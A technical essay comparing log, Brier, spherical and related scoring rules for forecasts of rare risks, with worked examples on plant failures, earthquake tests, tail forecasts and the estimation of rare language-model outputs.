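Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that the comparison with 1.9% is typical. When two forecasts of a yes-or-no event miss the true probability by the same number of percentage points in opposite directions, the log score gives a better expected score to the less certain forecast, the one closer to 50%. The spherical score gives a better expected score to the more certain forecast, and the Brier score gives both the same expected score.

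The proofs work by enlarging the error a little at a time. At equal distances from the true probability, the added penalty for a small step depends only on the score's weight, so a score punishes underestimates more if its weight is larger below the true probability than above it. For a risk under 50%, the weight is larger below for the log score, larger above for the spherical score, and equal on both sides for the Brier score. For an event with a probability above 50%, the log and spherical scores switch directions, so the log score punishes overestimates more.

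Under the log score, the forecast with the larger absolute error can have the smaller expected penalty, as Machete also shows. In the plant's case, any report between 1% and about 3.7% has a smaller expected penalty than a report of 0.1%. This includes a report of 3.6%, which is off by 2.6 percentage points, while 0.1% is off by only 0.9.

Machete therefore recommends the log score for forecasts of drought in the UK, where underestimating the chance may make water companies too relaxed about usage, and the spherical score for forecasts of extreme inflation, since shoppers may panic and buy early if the chance is overestimated. The advice about inflation looks weak, because the two spherical penalties for the plant differ by only 4%, which would hardly discourage anyone from exaggerating.

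### Equal ratios

A forecaster can understate a 1% risk by at most one percentage point but can overstate it by up to 99. A tenfold underestimate is off by 0.9 points, while a tenfold overestimate is off by 9. The Brier penalty depends only on the distance between the forecast and the true probability, so overestimating by a factor of m always brings m² times the penalty of underestimating by the same factor, or 100 times in this example. The spherical penalty is 122 times as large for the overestimate. The log penalty is only 5 times as large, because the log score weights errors near zero more heavily, which offsets most of the difference in distance.

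For a tiny risk, the log score penalizes overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor, and the imbalance grows with the size of the error. If the true probability is q, an m-fold overestimate has an expected penalty of about (m − 1 − ln m) × q. This is 1.6 times the penalty for an m-fold underestimate when m is 2, and 26 times when m is 100.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved a matching result for the Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of rare, independent events in a given period. Under the log score, the expected penalty is always larger for overestimating the average rate by some factor than for underestimating it by the same factor. If a company with 1,000 plants should expect 10 failures a year, a Poisson forecast with an average of 100 failures has an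 expected penalty of 67, and one with an average of 1 has an expected penalty of 14.

But the direction can change with the quantity being forecast. For the width of a bell curve, Buchweitz and colleagues show that the log score penalizes a forecast half as wide as it should be more than one twice as wide. They also shifted real forecasts of weekly Covid-19 deaths in US states up or down by a fixed amount and rescored them. The log score favoured the forecasts that were too low. They attribute this to the forecasts' shape, which has a long tail of possible high death counts and a steep edge on the low side. Shifting such a forecast up leaves the lowest plausible counts with almost no probability. So a score that penalizes underestimating the probability of an event more than overestimating it can still favour forecasts that underestimate the number of deaths.

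### Weights that reverse the imbalance

Parulekar and Liu's family of weights, 1/tᵃ, makes it possible to choose which direction costs more. For a true risk q and an error by a factor of m, the expected penalties are

overestimate: q²⁻ᵃ × ∫ (u − 1)u⁻ᵃ du, for u from 1 to m

underestimate: q²⁻ᵃ × ∫ (u − 1)uᵃ⁻³ du, for u from 1 to m

The two penalties are equal when −a = a − 3, which gives a = 1.5. The score penalizes underestimates more than overestimates when the exponent is larger than this, and less when it is smaller. The true risk cancels out of the comparison. The table gives the penalty for an overestimate divided by the penalty for an underestimate by the same factor.

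| Exponent a | Matching score | Twofold error | Tenfold error | Hundredfold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | Log, for tiny risks | 1.6 | 4.8 | 26 |
| 1.5 | Boosting score, for tiny risks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Itakura-Saito loss | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.038 |

The Itakura-Saito loss is q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, where p is again the report. It penalizes a tenfold underestimate 4.8 times as much as a tenfold overestimate, which is the reverse of the log score's ratio for tiny risks.

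The boosting score penalizes overestimating and underestimating a tiny risk by the same factor almost exactly equally. Its expected penalty depends on the ratio between the reported and true odds, and is the same whichever is larger. This symmetry nearly carries over to probabilities because a tiny risk's odds and probability are almost equal. Even for the plant, the expected penalty for reporting 10% is only about 8% higher than for reporting 0.1%.

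The Itakura-Saito loss is awkward to use when only the outcomes are known, because it then has no lower limit. An exponent between 1.5 and 2 avoids that problem. With a = 1.75, for example, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is 2.2 times the penalty for a tenfold overestimate. A proper score for ordinary yes-or-no outcomes can therefore punish underestimating a small risk by some factor more than overestimating it by the same factor, but the log, Brier and spherical scores do not.

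### A ranking that reverses

The choice of exponent changed which method looked best in a test on language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods for estimating how often a model would rank a given token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely next one. The test used three small transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, with one, two and four layers. It also used eight sources of random input, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish text. For each model and source, Wu and Hilton picked 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use the equivalent of only 65,536 runs of the model, so running it and counting would nearly always give zero.

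Wu and Hilton graded the estimates with the Itakura-Saito loss because it is proper and depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the truth. Under squared error, the most likely tokens would have determined the result. In their example, the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰ and the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the squared error is about 10⁻²⁰, while the Itakura-Saito loss is about 206.

Parulekar and Liu reran the test with different exponents. They multiplied each penalty by qᵃ⁻², so that a tenfold error counted the same however rare the token was. They also added a tiny constant to t in the weight, which keeps the loss finite when a method returns zero.

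Two of the methods matter most here. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), from the original test, splits the model's internal activity into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent. It tends to overestimate. GA-AMLS, which Parulekar and Liu designed, works towards the rare output through a series of less rare stages. Its estimates are centred closer to the truth, but some are far too low. The average losses were:

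| Model | QLD, a = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, a = 1.5 | QLD, a = 2 | GA-AMLS, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | about 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input source under the balanced exponent, but QLD had the lower loss in all 24 under the exponent that penalizes underestimates more heavily.

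GA-AMLS's lead under the balanced exponent is the less certain part of this result. Each reference value comes from four billion runs. A one-in-a-billion output should appear only about four times in that many runs, so its reference value has a standard error of almost 50%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the least reliable reference values, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at a = 1.5.

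QLD won at a = 2, but its estimates may still be far too high. An estimate about 400 times too high gets an Itakura-Saito loss of about 5, the same as one only 8 times too low. QLD's average loss was between 3 and 7 in 16 of the 24 combinations, which is consistent with estimates that are typically hundreds of times too high. A safety team that chose its method by this loss would rarely underestimate a risk by much, but it could greatly overestimate many of them.

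For audits of catastrophic risk, Parulekar and Liu suggest exponents of 3 to 6. Without the small constant, the loss would then penalize a tenfold underestimate between 100 and about 350,000 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. With an exponent of 6, the loss is nearly a test of whether a method ever underestimates the risk.

### What an unsure forecaster should report

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster with a range of estimates for a risk such as human extinction should rationally report the higher end, because the log score gives an infinite penalty for a report of zero if the event happens. This would be one reason to suspect that published estimates are inflated.

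Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of some event is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The overall chance of the event is then 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.000001, or about 0.5%, and that is the best report under the log, Brier, spherical and every other strictly proper score. If the risk is q, lowering a report of t slightly raises the expected penalty at a rate of (q − t) times the weight at t. Averaged over the possible values of q, this rate is zero when t is their mean, however large the weight is. Narayanan and Kapoor write in a footnote that the incentive is to report the mean, although the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a "true belief".

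The mean can be far from both the median and the high end. If the forecaster is 90% sure that the risk is one in a million and gives a 10% chance that it is 1%, the mean is 0.1%. The median is one in a million, a thousand times lower, and the high end is ten times higher. In this case, reporting the high end has a slightly larger expected penalty under the log score (0.0067) than reporting the low end (0.0059).

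The argument is partly right. When a range covers several orders of magnitude, the mean is usually much closer to the top than a typical guess in the middle. A forecaster with equal credence in 1% and one in a million might take the midpoint on a ratio scale and report one in 10,000. That report has an expected log penalty of 0.036 if the true risk is 1%, a hundred times higher, but only 0.00009 if the true risk is one in a million, a hundred times lower. The forecaster has good reason to report more than one in 10,000, but should stop at 0.5%, the mean of the two risks.

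Buchweitz and colleagues derive a similar result for forecasts of counts when conditions may change. If a company's rate of 10 failures a year is equally likely to double or to halve, the best single Poisson rate to report under the log score is 12.5, the mean of 20 and 5. The forecaster should report a rate above 10 even though, for any fixed true rate, the log score penalizes overestimating by a given factor more than underestimating by that factor.

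A forecaster who refuses to say how likely each value in the range is cannot calculate a mean. One alternative is to choose the report with the smallest worst-case expected loss. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) shows that, under broad conditions, this means reporting the probability in the range with the largest unavoidable expected loss. For a range from one in a million to 1%, that probability is 1%, so this forecaster should report the high end. The same is true under the Brier and spherical scores, so the log score's infinite penalty does not explain why the high end is the best report.

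Grünwald and Dawid also consider a forecaster who minimizes the worst-case excess loss, meaning the loss beyond what nobody could avoid. They regard this as the more natural aim in many statistical problems. For the same range, the best report is then 0.5% under Brier but only about 0.37% under log, the supposedly more alarmist score.

The rule about the mean can fail if the person grading the estimates weights cases differently depending on their true probability, as Parulekar and Liu do with their factor of qᵃ⁻². They correctly note that the true probability is still the best report when it is known. When it is uncertain, an a below 2 lowers the best report, because the factor then gives more weight to cases with a lower true probability. With a = 1.5 and equal credence in 1% and one in a million, the best report falls from 0.5% to one in 10,000. With a = 2 the factor is always 1, so the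 best report is the mean again.

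## How many outcomes does it take for a score to expose a bad estimate of a rare risk?

A track record has a limited number of outcomes, so luck can easily hide a small difference in expected penalty between two forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that luck hides overestimates of rare risks almost permanently. Suppose forecaster A puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1% and forecaster B puts it at one in a million. They say that even if A has the better track record, nobody should trust A's estimate more, because A may have earned that record on everyday questions while overestimating rare risks ten-thousandfold.

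Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters answer different sets of questions, and in each set the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters know every true probability. The accurate forecaster always reports it, while the cautious one reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster must answer around a hundred million questions under the log score, and a trillion under Brier, before the accurate one has a 95% chance of the better average score. They conclude that a systematic overestimate of rare risks is "empirically undetectable".

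A footnote gives the reasoning. The floor, e, is 0.01 here. The two forecasters differ only on questions with a true probability below e, which make up a fraction e of the total. On those questions, the average gap between their scores is proportional to e under log and e² under Brier, so over all questions it is proportional to e² under log and e³ under Brier. The variance of a single score is about 0.1 under either rule, so the chance error in an average over N questions is about √(0.1/N). For that error to be smaller than the gap, N must be on the order of 1/e⁴ under log and 1/e⁶ under Brier.

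These figures are orders of magnitude, and including the constants makes them larger. The gap is about e²/4 under log and e³/3 under Brier, and the variances are 0.25 and 0.039, respectively. The accurate forecaster then needs about 2 billion questions under log and 2 trillion under Brier.

### Giving both forecasters the same questions

The result depends heavily on assuming that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, a grader can compare their scores question by question. In the table, "luck" is the standard deviation of the difference between their losses on one question. The number of questions needed is (1.645 × luck ÷ gap)², which gives a 95% chance if the luck follows a bell curve.

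| | Log | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap per question | 0.0000252 | 0.000000333 |
| Luck, different questions | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Luck, same questions | 0.00503 | 0.0000578 |
| Needed, different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Needed, same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |

Nearly all the luck in the original version comes from questions that have nothing to do with rare risks. One forecaster gets an easy election and the other a hard one, and the difference swamps everything else. When both answer the same questions, they give identical reports on 99% of them, so those questions add nothing to the difference. (Developers who reward language models with such scores have to deal with the same kind of noise.)

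Pairing also removes the Brier score's disadvantage. The Brier score reduces the score gap on rare risks far more than the log score does, but it reduces the random variation on those questions by about as much.

Out of 100,000 shared questions, about 1,000 have a true probability below 1%. The accurate forecaster's reports on these add up to 5 expected events and the cautious forecaster's to 10, so the comparison depends entirely on whether the number of events is more consistent with 5 or with 10. With so few events, the distribution of their count is skewed, and allowing for that raises the number of questions needed to roughly 140,000 under the log score and 100,000 under the Brier score.

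The accurate forecaster can take the lead much sooner, with about a 97% chance of being ahead after 500 shared questions under either score. But that chance is so high only because about five of the questions concern risks below 1%, and probably none of those events has happened yet. A forecaster who reported zero for all five would be even further ahead. By 20,000 questions, when the expected number of such events reaches one, the accurate forecaster's chance of being ahead under log has dropped to about 82%. A grader should therefore check how large the gap is compared with the variation due to chance, as well as who is ahead.

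Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about everyday skill still applies after the change. If the accurate forecaster were off by 0.06 percentage points on each of the other questions, the Brier penalty for those errors would cancel its advantage on rare risks. Under log, an error of 0.36 percentage points or less would be enough. Scoring the rare questions separately avoids this problem, and a grader could then detect the mistake with about 1,000 of them, though that is still a lot of questions.

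### Rankings of real forecasters

It is hard to get forecasters to answer the same questions. On many forecasting sites, people choose which questions to answer, and they can improve their Brier scores by picking easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which looks for signs of skill in forecasters' written explanations, adjusts for this by subtracting the average Brier score on each question from each forecaster's score and dividing by the standard deviation.

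The subtraction has much the same effect as pairing, but dividing by the standard deviation is a bad idea for rare events. Suppose three forecasters report 0.5%, 1% and 1.5% for a true risk of 1%. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier losses are much closer together than if it does, so the division magnifies the differences about a hundred times more. The 0.5% report therefore gets the best expected score, although the 1% report is correct.

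Merkle and Steyvers faced this shortage of shared questions. Their data covered more than 1,000 people and 200 questions, but they ranked ten forecasters on just 21 questions that all ten had answered. The Brier and log rankings hardly agreed. The forecaster who came first under log was fourth under Brier, and half the group moved by at least four places.

If a forecaster reports 1% for an event that then happens, that one event raises their average log loss over 21 questions by 0.22, slightly more than the gap between first and fourth place in the log ranking. It raises their average Brier loss by only 0.047. Twenty-one outcomes are too few to tell which ranking is closer to the forecasters' real skill.

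Merkle and Steyvers also compared 624 forecasters with the crowd's average forecast on the questions each person had answered. The average beat 519 of them under Brier, and a similar share, a little over 80%, under log and every other score they tried that treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. Under a proper score that mainly punishes low reports for events that happen, the average beat only 333, or about half. The crowd did well when things stayed as they were but badly when things changed. This score is an extreme choice, as Merkle and Steyvers acknowledge, because it gives practically the same result for any report between about 70% and 100%. But the comparison shows that the familiar finding that a crowd's average beats most individuals can depend on how heavily the score penalizes missed surprises.

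### When the same risk repeats

The choice of score matters less when each forecaster applies a single probability to many similar cases. Suppose one model gives each of 1,000 similar plants a 1% risk of failure and another gives each a 0.1% risk. Their total scores depend only on how many plants fail. The 1% model gets the better log score if at least four plants fail, and the better Brier and spherical scores if at least six do.

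If the true risk is 1%, the log score ranks the two models correctly 99% of the time, compared with 93% for the Brier and spherical scores. If the true risk is 0.1%, the log score wrongly ranks the 1% model higher 2% of the time, and the other two scores almost never do. All three scores depend only on the number of failures, and differ only in how many failures it takes to rank the 1% model higher.

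Serafini and colleagues worked out how many outcomes it takes for a score to expose a bad earthquake forecast. Their paper concerns the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group that tests forecasting models against later earthquakes. The models divide a region into cells and estimate the probability of at least one earthquake in each. In the simplest version of their test, one forecast gives every cell a probability of 0.1% and the other gives a third of that.

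The paper uses the number of cells with an earthquake to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true earthquake rate, then converts it into an interval for the expected difference in score between the two forecasts. A forecast is preferred under a score only if the whole interval favours it. With 10,000 cells, one forecast predicts 10 cells with an earthquake and the other predicts 3.3. The table gives the probability that the better forecast is preferred under each score. The rows for 20,000 cells apply the same method to a case that the paper shows only as a graph.

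| Cells | True probability | Log | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 30% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 0.033% | 15% | 15% |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 53% | 36% |
| 20,000 | 0.033% | 35% | 50% |

At 10,000 cells, there is usually no winner under either score, even though one forecast is three times the other. The wrong forecast wins at most 0.05% of the time. The log score's advantage in the first row comes entirely from the case of exactly 12 active cells, which produces a winner under the log score but not under Brier. At 20,000 cells, the higher forecast, when right, wins more often under the log score, while the lower forecast, when right, wins more often under Brier, by about the same margin. By 50,000 cells, if the higher forecast is right, it wins about 86% of the time under the log score and about 73% under Brier.

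More data would not have fixed the score that the earthquake group had been using. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score, which treats forecasts as bets against one another, is improper when more than two forecasts compete or when each competes against a reference forecast. With a reference forecast five times too high, 10,000 cells and a true probability of 0.1%, the score led to choosing the wrong forecast 33% of the time and the right one practically never.

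Real cells have different probabilities, and earthquakes cluster, so there is less evidence than the number of cells suggests. In a more realistic simulation with 8,993 cells covering Italy, the usual bell-curve confidence intervals worked tolerably for the log score but were unreliable for the Brier score. Serafini and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) applies the same idea to forecasts of many quantities at once, by measuring how often a score detects a deliberately introduced error. Some scores may detect these errors less often as the number of quantities grows.

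### Waiting for the first event

Suppose that a model reports a risk of one in a million for plants with a true risk of 1%. Each plant that runs safely increases the model's lead over an honest forecaster, who reports 1%, by about 0.01 under log and 0.0001 under Brier. The first failure lowers its lead by 9.2 under log and 0.02 under Brier. Under log, the honest forecaster is then ahead unless more than 916 plants have already run safely, which has a probability of about one in 10,000. Under Brier, the model stays ahead if at least 199 plants have already run safely, which has a probability of 14%.

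So one event is nearly always enough for the log score to expose the model, but it can take many outcomes to see one. If each plant has a 1% risk of failure, it takes 299 plants to have a 95% chance of at least one failure. If the risk is one in a million, it takes about 3 million.

An overestimate can be much quicker to find. If a forecaster reports 1% for a one-in-a-million risk, 299 safe plants are strong evidence against the report, since a true risk of 1% would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Narayanan and Kapoor write that evaluations of skill are insensitive to overestimates of rare risks and extremely sensitive to underestimates. This fairly describes the log penalty after an event, but for a risk that repeats, the number of cases needed to expose a very large error is about three divided by the reported or true probability, whichever is higher. Overestimates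 of tiny risks are therefore easier to catch if there are comparable cases to count, but there are none for human extinction.

### Forecasting how bad it will be

Some forecasts give a whole probability distribution over an amount, such as the damage from a failure in dollars. The distribution's tail describes how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper score can reliably separate a true distribution from rivals with a heavier tail. For any margin, however small, there is a rival with the wrong tail whose expected score is within that margin of the best possible.

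The rival in the proof is a mixture of the true distribution and a small share, λ, of a heavy-tailed one. If outcomes came from the mixture, a proper score would give the mixture at least as good an expected score as the true distribution. Only a fraction λ of those outcomes would come from the heavy-tailed part, and the mixture's average advantage on them can't exceed a fixed amount. Its average disadvantage on the rest, which come from the true distribution, is therefore at most λ/(1 − λ) times that amount. This limit shrinks with λ, but the mixture's tail stays too heavy for any λ above zero.

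Suppose the true probability that damage exceeds x million dollars is 1/x⁴, for x of at least 1. A rival forecast gives a one-in-a-million chance that this probability is 1/x instead. It overstates the probability of damage above $1 billion about a thousandfold and implies infinite average damage, but its expected log penalty exceeds the true forecast's by at most about 0.000001.

The theorem also covers proper scores weighted toward extreme outcomes, so using one of them doesn't remove the problem. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that using several scores together doesn't remove it either.

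Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, doubt that this matters much in practice. Statisticians routinely fit distributions to extremes by minimizing the log loss, and estimation theory guarantees that, under suitable conditions, these estimates approach the true values as data accumulate. Wessel and colleagues also object that an earlier proof for one score sets no limit on how far out the rival forecast's tail begins, so the rival might differ from the truth only for events too extreme for anyone ever to observe.

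They tested this with 1,000 simulated values from a distribution whose tail depended on a single number, set to 0.5. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier loss at every possible threshold. With this score, they recovered the right number when everything else about the distribution was known. When they also had to estimate the location of the distribution's main body, they recovered the location but not the tail number. With a version of the score that counted only thresholds in the top 10%, they recovered the tail number but not the location.

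Both results can be right because they rest on different assumptions. The theorem allows any rival. Wessel and colleagues considered only rivals from one family, in which the number that sets the extreme tail also affects moderately large values, so they had plenty of relevant data. Restricting the rivals this way is sensible for wind if storms are roughly stronger versions of ordinary wind, but it is much less safe for a plant if its worst failures have causes that play no part in the ordinary ones.

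Even for wind, training took a lot of data. Training on the weighted score improved forecasts of the strongest tenth of winds by about 1.3% on average, as measured by that score. But training on 21 months of records from a single weather station helped little, and higher thresholds required more stations.

A newer method avoids the theorem by changing what the score measures. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, keep only the largest observations and divide each by a high threshold, which is itself one of the observations and rises as the sample grows. If the tail follows a power law, these ratios increasingly depend only on its exponent, so an ordinary proper score can rank forecasts by that exponent. The method leaves most of the data unused, requires the user to choose how many observations count as extreme, and relies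 on the power law being right.

Allen and colleagues suggest checking the tail directly instead of relying on a score. They compare the number of outcomes above a high threshold with the number the forecasts predicted, then check whether the sizes of those outcomes also match the forecasts. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster can predict the right number of disasters and still be badly wrong about their size.

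## What does a model that is too simple report about rare cases under each score?

A model that has to give one probability to a mixed group of cases gets its best expected score by reporting the group's average risk. This is true of any strictly proper score, including the log, Brier and spherical scores. Suppose a company owns 1,000 plants, of which 900 have a 0.1% annual risk of failure and 100 have a 9.1% risk. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, its best report for every plant is the average risk, 1%.

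The model gives every plant the same report, so only the average of q affects the total expected loss. It should therefore report that average, just as a forecaster who is unsure of a single plant's risk should report the mean of the possible values.

A report of 1% gives the right total, about 10 failures a year. But it understates the risk by a factor of nine at the dangerous plants, where about nine of the ten failures will happen. Changing the score can't fix this. The company needs information that separates the dangerous plants from the rest, such as maintenance records, and a model that can use it.

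### One parameter, several kinds of case

The choice of score starts to matter when a model can give different reports for different kinds of case but can't set each one independently. Most models have far fewer parameters than there are kinds of case, so changing a parameter to correct one report will make another less accurate.

The account of proper scores by Buja and colleagues shows how each score settles the conflict. Suppose a developer raises a parameter very slightly. The expected loss on each case then changes at a rate of (p − q) × w(p) × s, where w(p) is the score's tail weight at the reported probability and s is how fast that report changes with the parameter. At the best fit, these changes cancel out:

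sum over all cases of (q − p) × w(p) × s = 0.

A case therefore influences the fit more if its report is far off in percentage points, if the score puts a large weight on reports of that size, or if the parameter strongly affects its report. For the company's 1,000 plants, w(p) and s are the same for every plant, so they drop out of the equation and leave the average. When reports differ, the log score gives extra influence to cases with reports near 0 or 100%, and the spherical score to cases with reports near 50%.

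If the model can match the true probability in every case, every term in the sum is zero and the weights don't matter. With enough data, all strictly proper scores then lead to the same fit. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) illustrates this with a standard type of model for yes-or-no events. It also shows that when the model has the wrong form, the scores lead to the same fit only under special symmetry conditions, which real data will probably violate. In the paper's simulations, breaking those conditions changed the fitted parameters, the forecasts and the decisions users would base on them, by amounts that varied from case to case.

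### Two safeguards that fail together

Suppose each of two safeguards at a plant fails 5% of the time, and both fail together 2% of the time because they share a power supply. If they were independent, they would fail together only 0.25% of the time. A model that assumes independence has one parameter, x, the probability that a single safeguard fails, and it gives x² as the probability that both fail. Matching the single failure rate requires an x of 5%, while matching the joint failure rate requires an x of 14.1%, so the model can't match both.

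If we fit the model to equal numbers of single and joint tests, the best x under the Brier score minimizes (x − 0.05)² + (x² − 0.02)². The slope of this expression is zero when 2x³ + 0.96x − 0.05 = 0, so x is 5.2%. Under the log score, setting the slope to zero gives 3x² + 0.95x − 0.09 = 0, so x is 7.6%.

The table also gives results for a second pair of safeguards, which each fail 20% of the time but fail together only 1% of the time. This could happen if one is vulnerable to cold and the other to heat. The last row uses the boosting score, which puts even more weight near zero than the log score does.

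| Score | Single (true 5%) | Joint (true 2%) | Single (true 20%) | Joint (true 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 7.6% | 0.58% | 16.9% | 2.8% |
| Brier | 5.2% | 0.27% | 19.0% | 3.6% |
| Spherical | 5.2% | 0.27% | 19.3% | 3.7% |
| Boosting | 10.2% | 1.04% | 14.9% | 2.2% |

For the first pair, the model underestimates the risk of a joint failure by a factor of 3.4 under log and 7.5 under Brier and spherical. The Brier fit leaves an error of 1.7 percentage points on joint failures and 0.2 points on single ones. The larger error remains, even though Brier squares errors, because the parameter x has little effect on the joint report. Raising x by one point raises x² by only about a tenth of a point. Under the log score, the weight at the joint report is 12 times the weight at the single report, which makes up for much of this weak effect.

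The log fit forecasts double failures better than the Brier fit does, but single failures worse. In 1,000 tests of single safeguards and 1,000 tests of pairs, about 50 single safeguards and 20 pairs would fail. The log fit predicts 76 and 6, and the Brier fit predicts 52 and 3. The log fit's total squared error is about three times the Brier fit's. A maintenance manager ordering spare parts would want the Brier fit. Someone worried about losing both safeguards at once would probably want the log fit, although its estimate of 0.58% is still far below the true rate of 2%.

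With the second pair, assuming independence makes the model overestimate joint failures, and the log score lowers the estimate. So the log score brings the reported probability of a rare event closer to the truth in both examples, but it doesn't always raise it. Assuming independence can also cause overestimates in practice, as it did with the QLD method in Parulekar and Liu's language-model tests.

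The log score's advantage shrinks quickly if joint tests are scarce. With ten single tests for every joint one, the log fit for the first pair gives a joint failure rate of 0.28%, a sevenfold underestimate. With a hundred single tests for every joint one, it gives 0.25%, which is just the square of the measured single rate. Accidents that involve several failures at once are usually a small part of the records, so this seriously limits what the choice of score can do. Giving the model a second parameter for joint failures would work much better, because it could then report the correct rates of 5% for single failures and 2% for joint ones under any of the scores.

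### When the log score's weight is in the wrong place

The log score puts as much weight near 100% as near zero. Fitting a simple model may therefore require a compromise between the two ends, and Buja and colleagues warn that the model can fit both badly.

An artificial example by Hand and Vinciotti illustrates the problem. Each point on a square has a probability that depends only on its direction from one corner, rising steadily from 0% along one side to 100% along the adjacent side. A straight line from the corner separates the points above 30% from those below, and a line at a different angle does the same for 50%. The model is an ordinary logistic regression, which computes the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of the two coordinates. Its dividing lines for different probabilities are always parallel, so it can't match both.

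Buja and colleagues simulated 4,000 points and fitted the model under the log score. The fitted line for 30% was nearly parallel to the true line for 50%. When they refitted the same model under a proper score with most of its weight near 30%, the 30% line moved close to its correct position, but each threshold would need its own fit.

They also tested this on the records of 724 people in a diabetes study. They split the records at random into a training set and a test set 400 times, using the log score for half of the splits and a score weighted towards high probabilities for the other half. The weighted score gave better decisions for users who would diagnose diabetes only at a probability above 95%, and the improvement was larger than chance would explain. At 90% the improvement was borderline, and at 50% the decisions were slightly worse.

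For rare dangers, the equivalent is a score that puts heavy weight only on probabilities near zero. Elliott and colleagues include one with a weight of 1/p, which gives a loss of p − 1 − ln p if the event happens and p if it doesn't. Its weight nearly matches the log score's near zero but is a hundredth as large at 99%. A developer whose data include both rare failures and near-certain events could use it to stop the near-certain events from distorting the fit.

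### Models with few distinct values

Some models can report only a few different probabilities. A risk register might have five grades, for example, and a small decision tree sorts all cases into a handful of groups. Under any strictly proper score, the best probability to report for each group is the average risk of its cases. But the score affects which cases should be grouped together.

Suppose there are three equally common kinds of plant, with risks of 0.1%, 5% and 12%, and the model can report only two different risks. Giving the first two kinds the same value adds 0.0012 to their combined Brier loss, while merging the last two adds 0.0025. Merging the first two is therefore better under the Brier score, and it is also better under the spherical score. Under the log score, the same merges add 0.031 and 0.016, so merging the last two is better.

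| Score | Report for 0.1% | Report for 5% | Report for 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Brier and spherical | 2.55% | 2.55% | 12% |

The log score makes the model accurate about the safest plants but less accurate about the most dangerous ones, whose risk it now understates by almost a third. An inspector who only has time to visit the worst plants would be better off with the Brier grouping. Accuracy about tiny risks is valuable when those risks are the main concern, as with a meltdown, but it can be of little use when they belong to the safe cases.

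Decision trees make such choices one split at a time. Buja and colleagues explain that tree-building methods all report the proportion of events in each final group but choose the splits differently. C4.5, a widely used method, uses entropy, which is the lowest expected log loss. Another method, CART, uses the Gini index, which is the lowest expected Brier loss.

Suppose a decision tree has room for one more split. One group contains the company's 1,000 plants, whose average risk is 1%. Another contains 1,000 cases whose average risk is 50%, half of them at 45% and half at 55%. Splitting the plants into safe and dangerous ones would cut the average log loss in that group by 0.018, and splitting the other group would cut it by 0.005. The same splits would cut the average Brier score by 0.0007 and 0.0025, respectively. So a tree that uses entropy would separate the dangerous plants from the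 safe ones, while one that uses the Gini index would separate the 45% cases from the 55% cases.

A model that can report many values, rather than two or three, can space them by a general rule. In *Efficient Representation of Large-Alphabet Probability Distributions*, Adler, Tang and Polyanskiy (2022) study how to store a long list of probabilities using only a few bits for each. They point out that this is equivalent to forecasting under the log score when the forecaster knows the true probabilities but can express them only with limited precision. The best density of values near a probability x is proportional to the cube root of f(x)/x, where f(x) is how common probabilities near x are. Values should therefore be closer together near zero. For squared error, even spacing gives the best guarantee when nobody knows which probabilities will come up.

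The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no events if we replace 1/x with each score's weight. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a model with 100 values should use them roughly as follows.

| Score | Values below 1% | Values below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 3.4 | 16 |
| Brier | 1 | 10 |
| Spherical | 0.8 | 8.4 |

These differences are smaller than the differences in weight because the density is proportional to the cube root of the weight. The log score's weight is 25 times as high at 1% as at 50%, but the density is only about three times as high.

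The effect is much larger when most of the true probabilities are tiny. For a list of 100,000 words with 256 possible values for each word's frequency, the spacing that Adler and colleagues recommend puts about 175 of the values below 1%. Even spacing would put only two or three there, so nearly every word would get the same stored value. In their tests on word frequencies, DNA sequences and simulated data, the recommended spacing reduced the expected log penalty for lists of this size from around 0.5 bits per entry to 0.0001.

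### Training weather forecasts on the extremes

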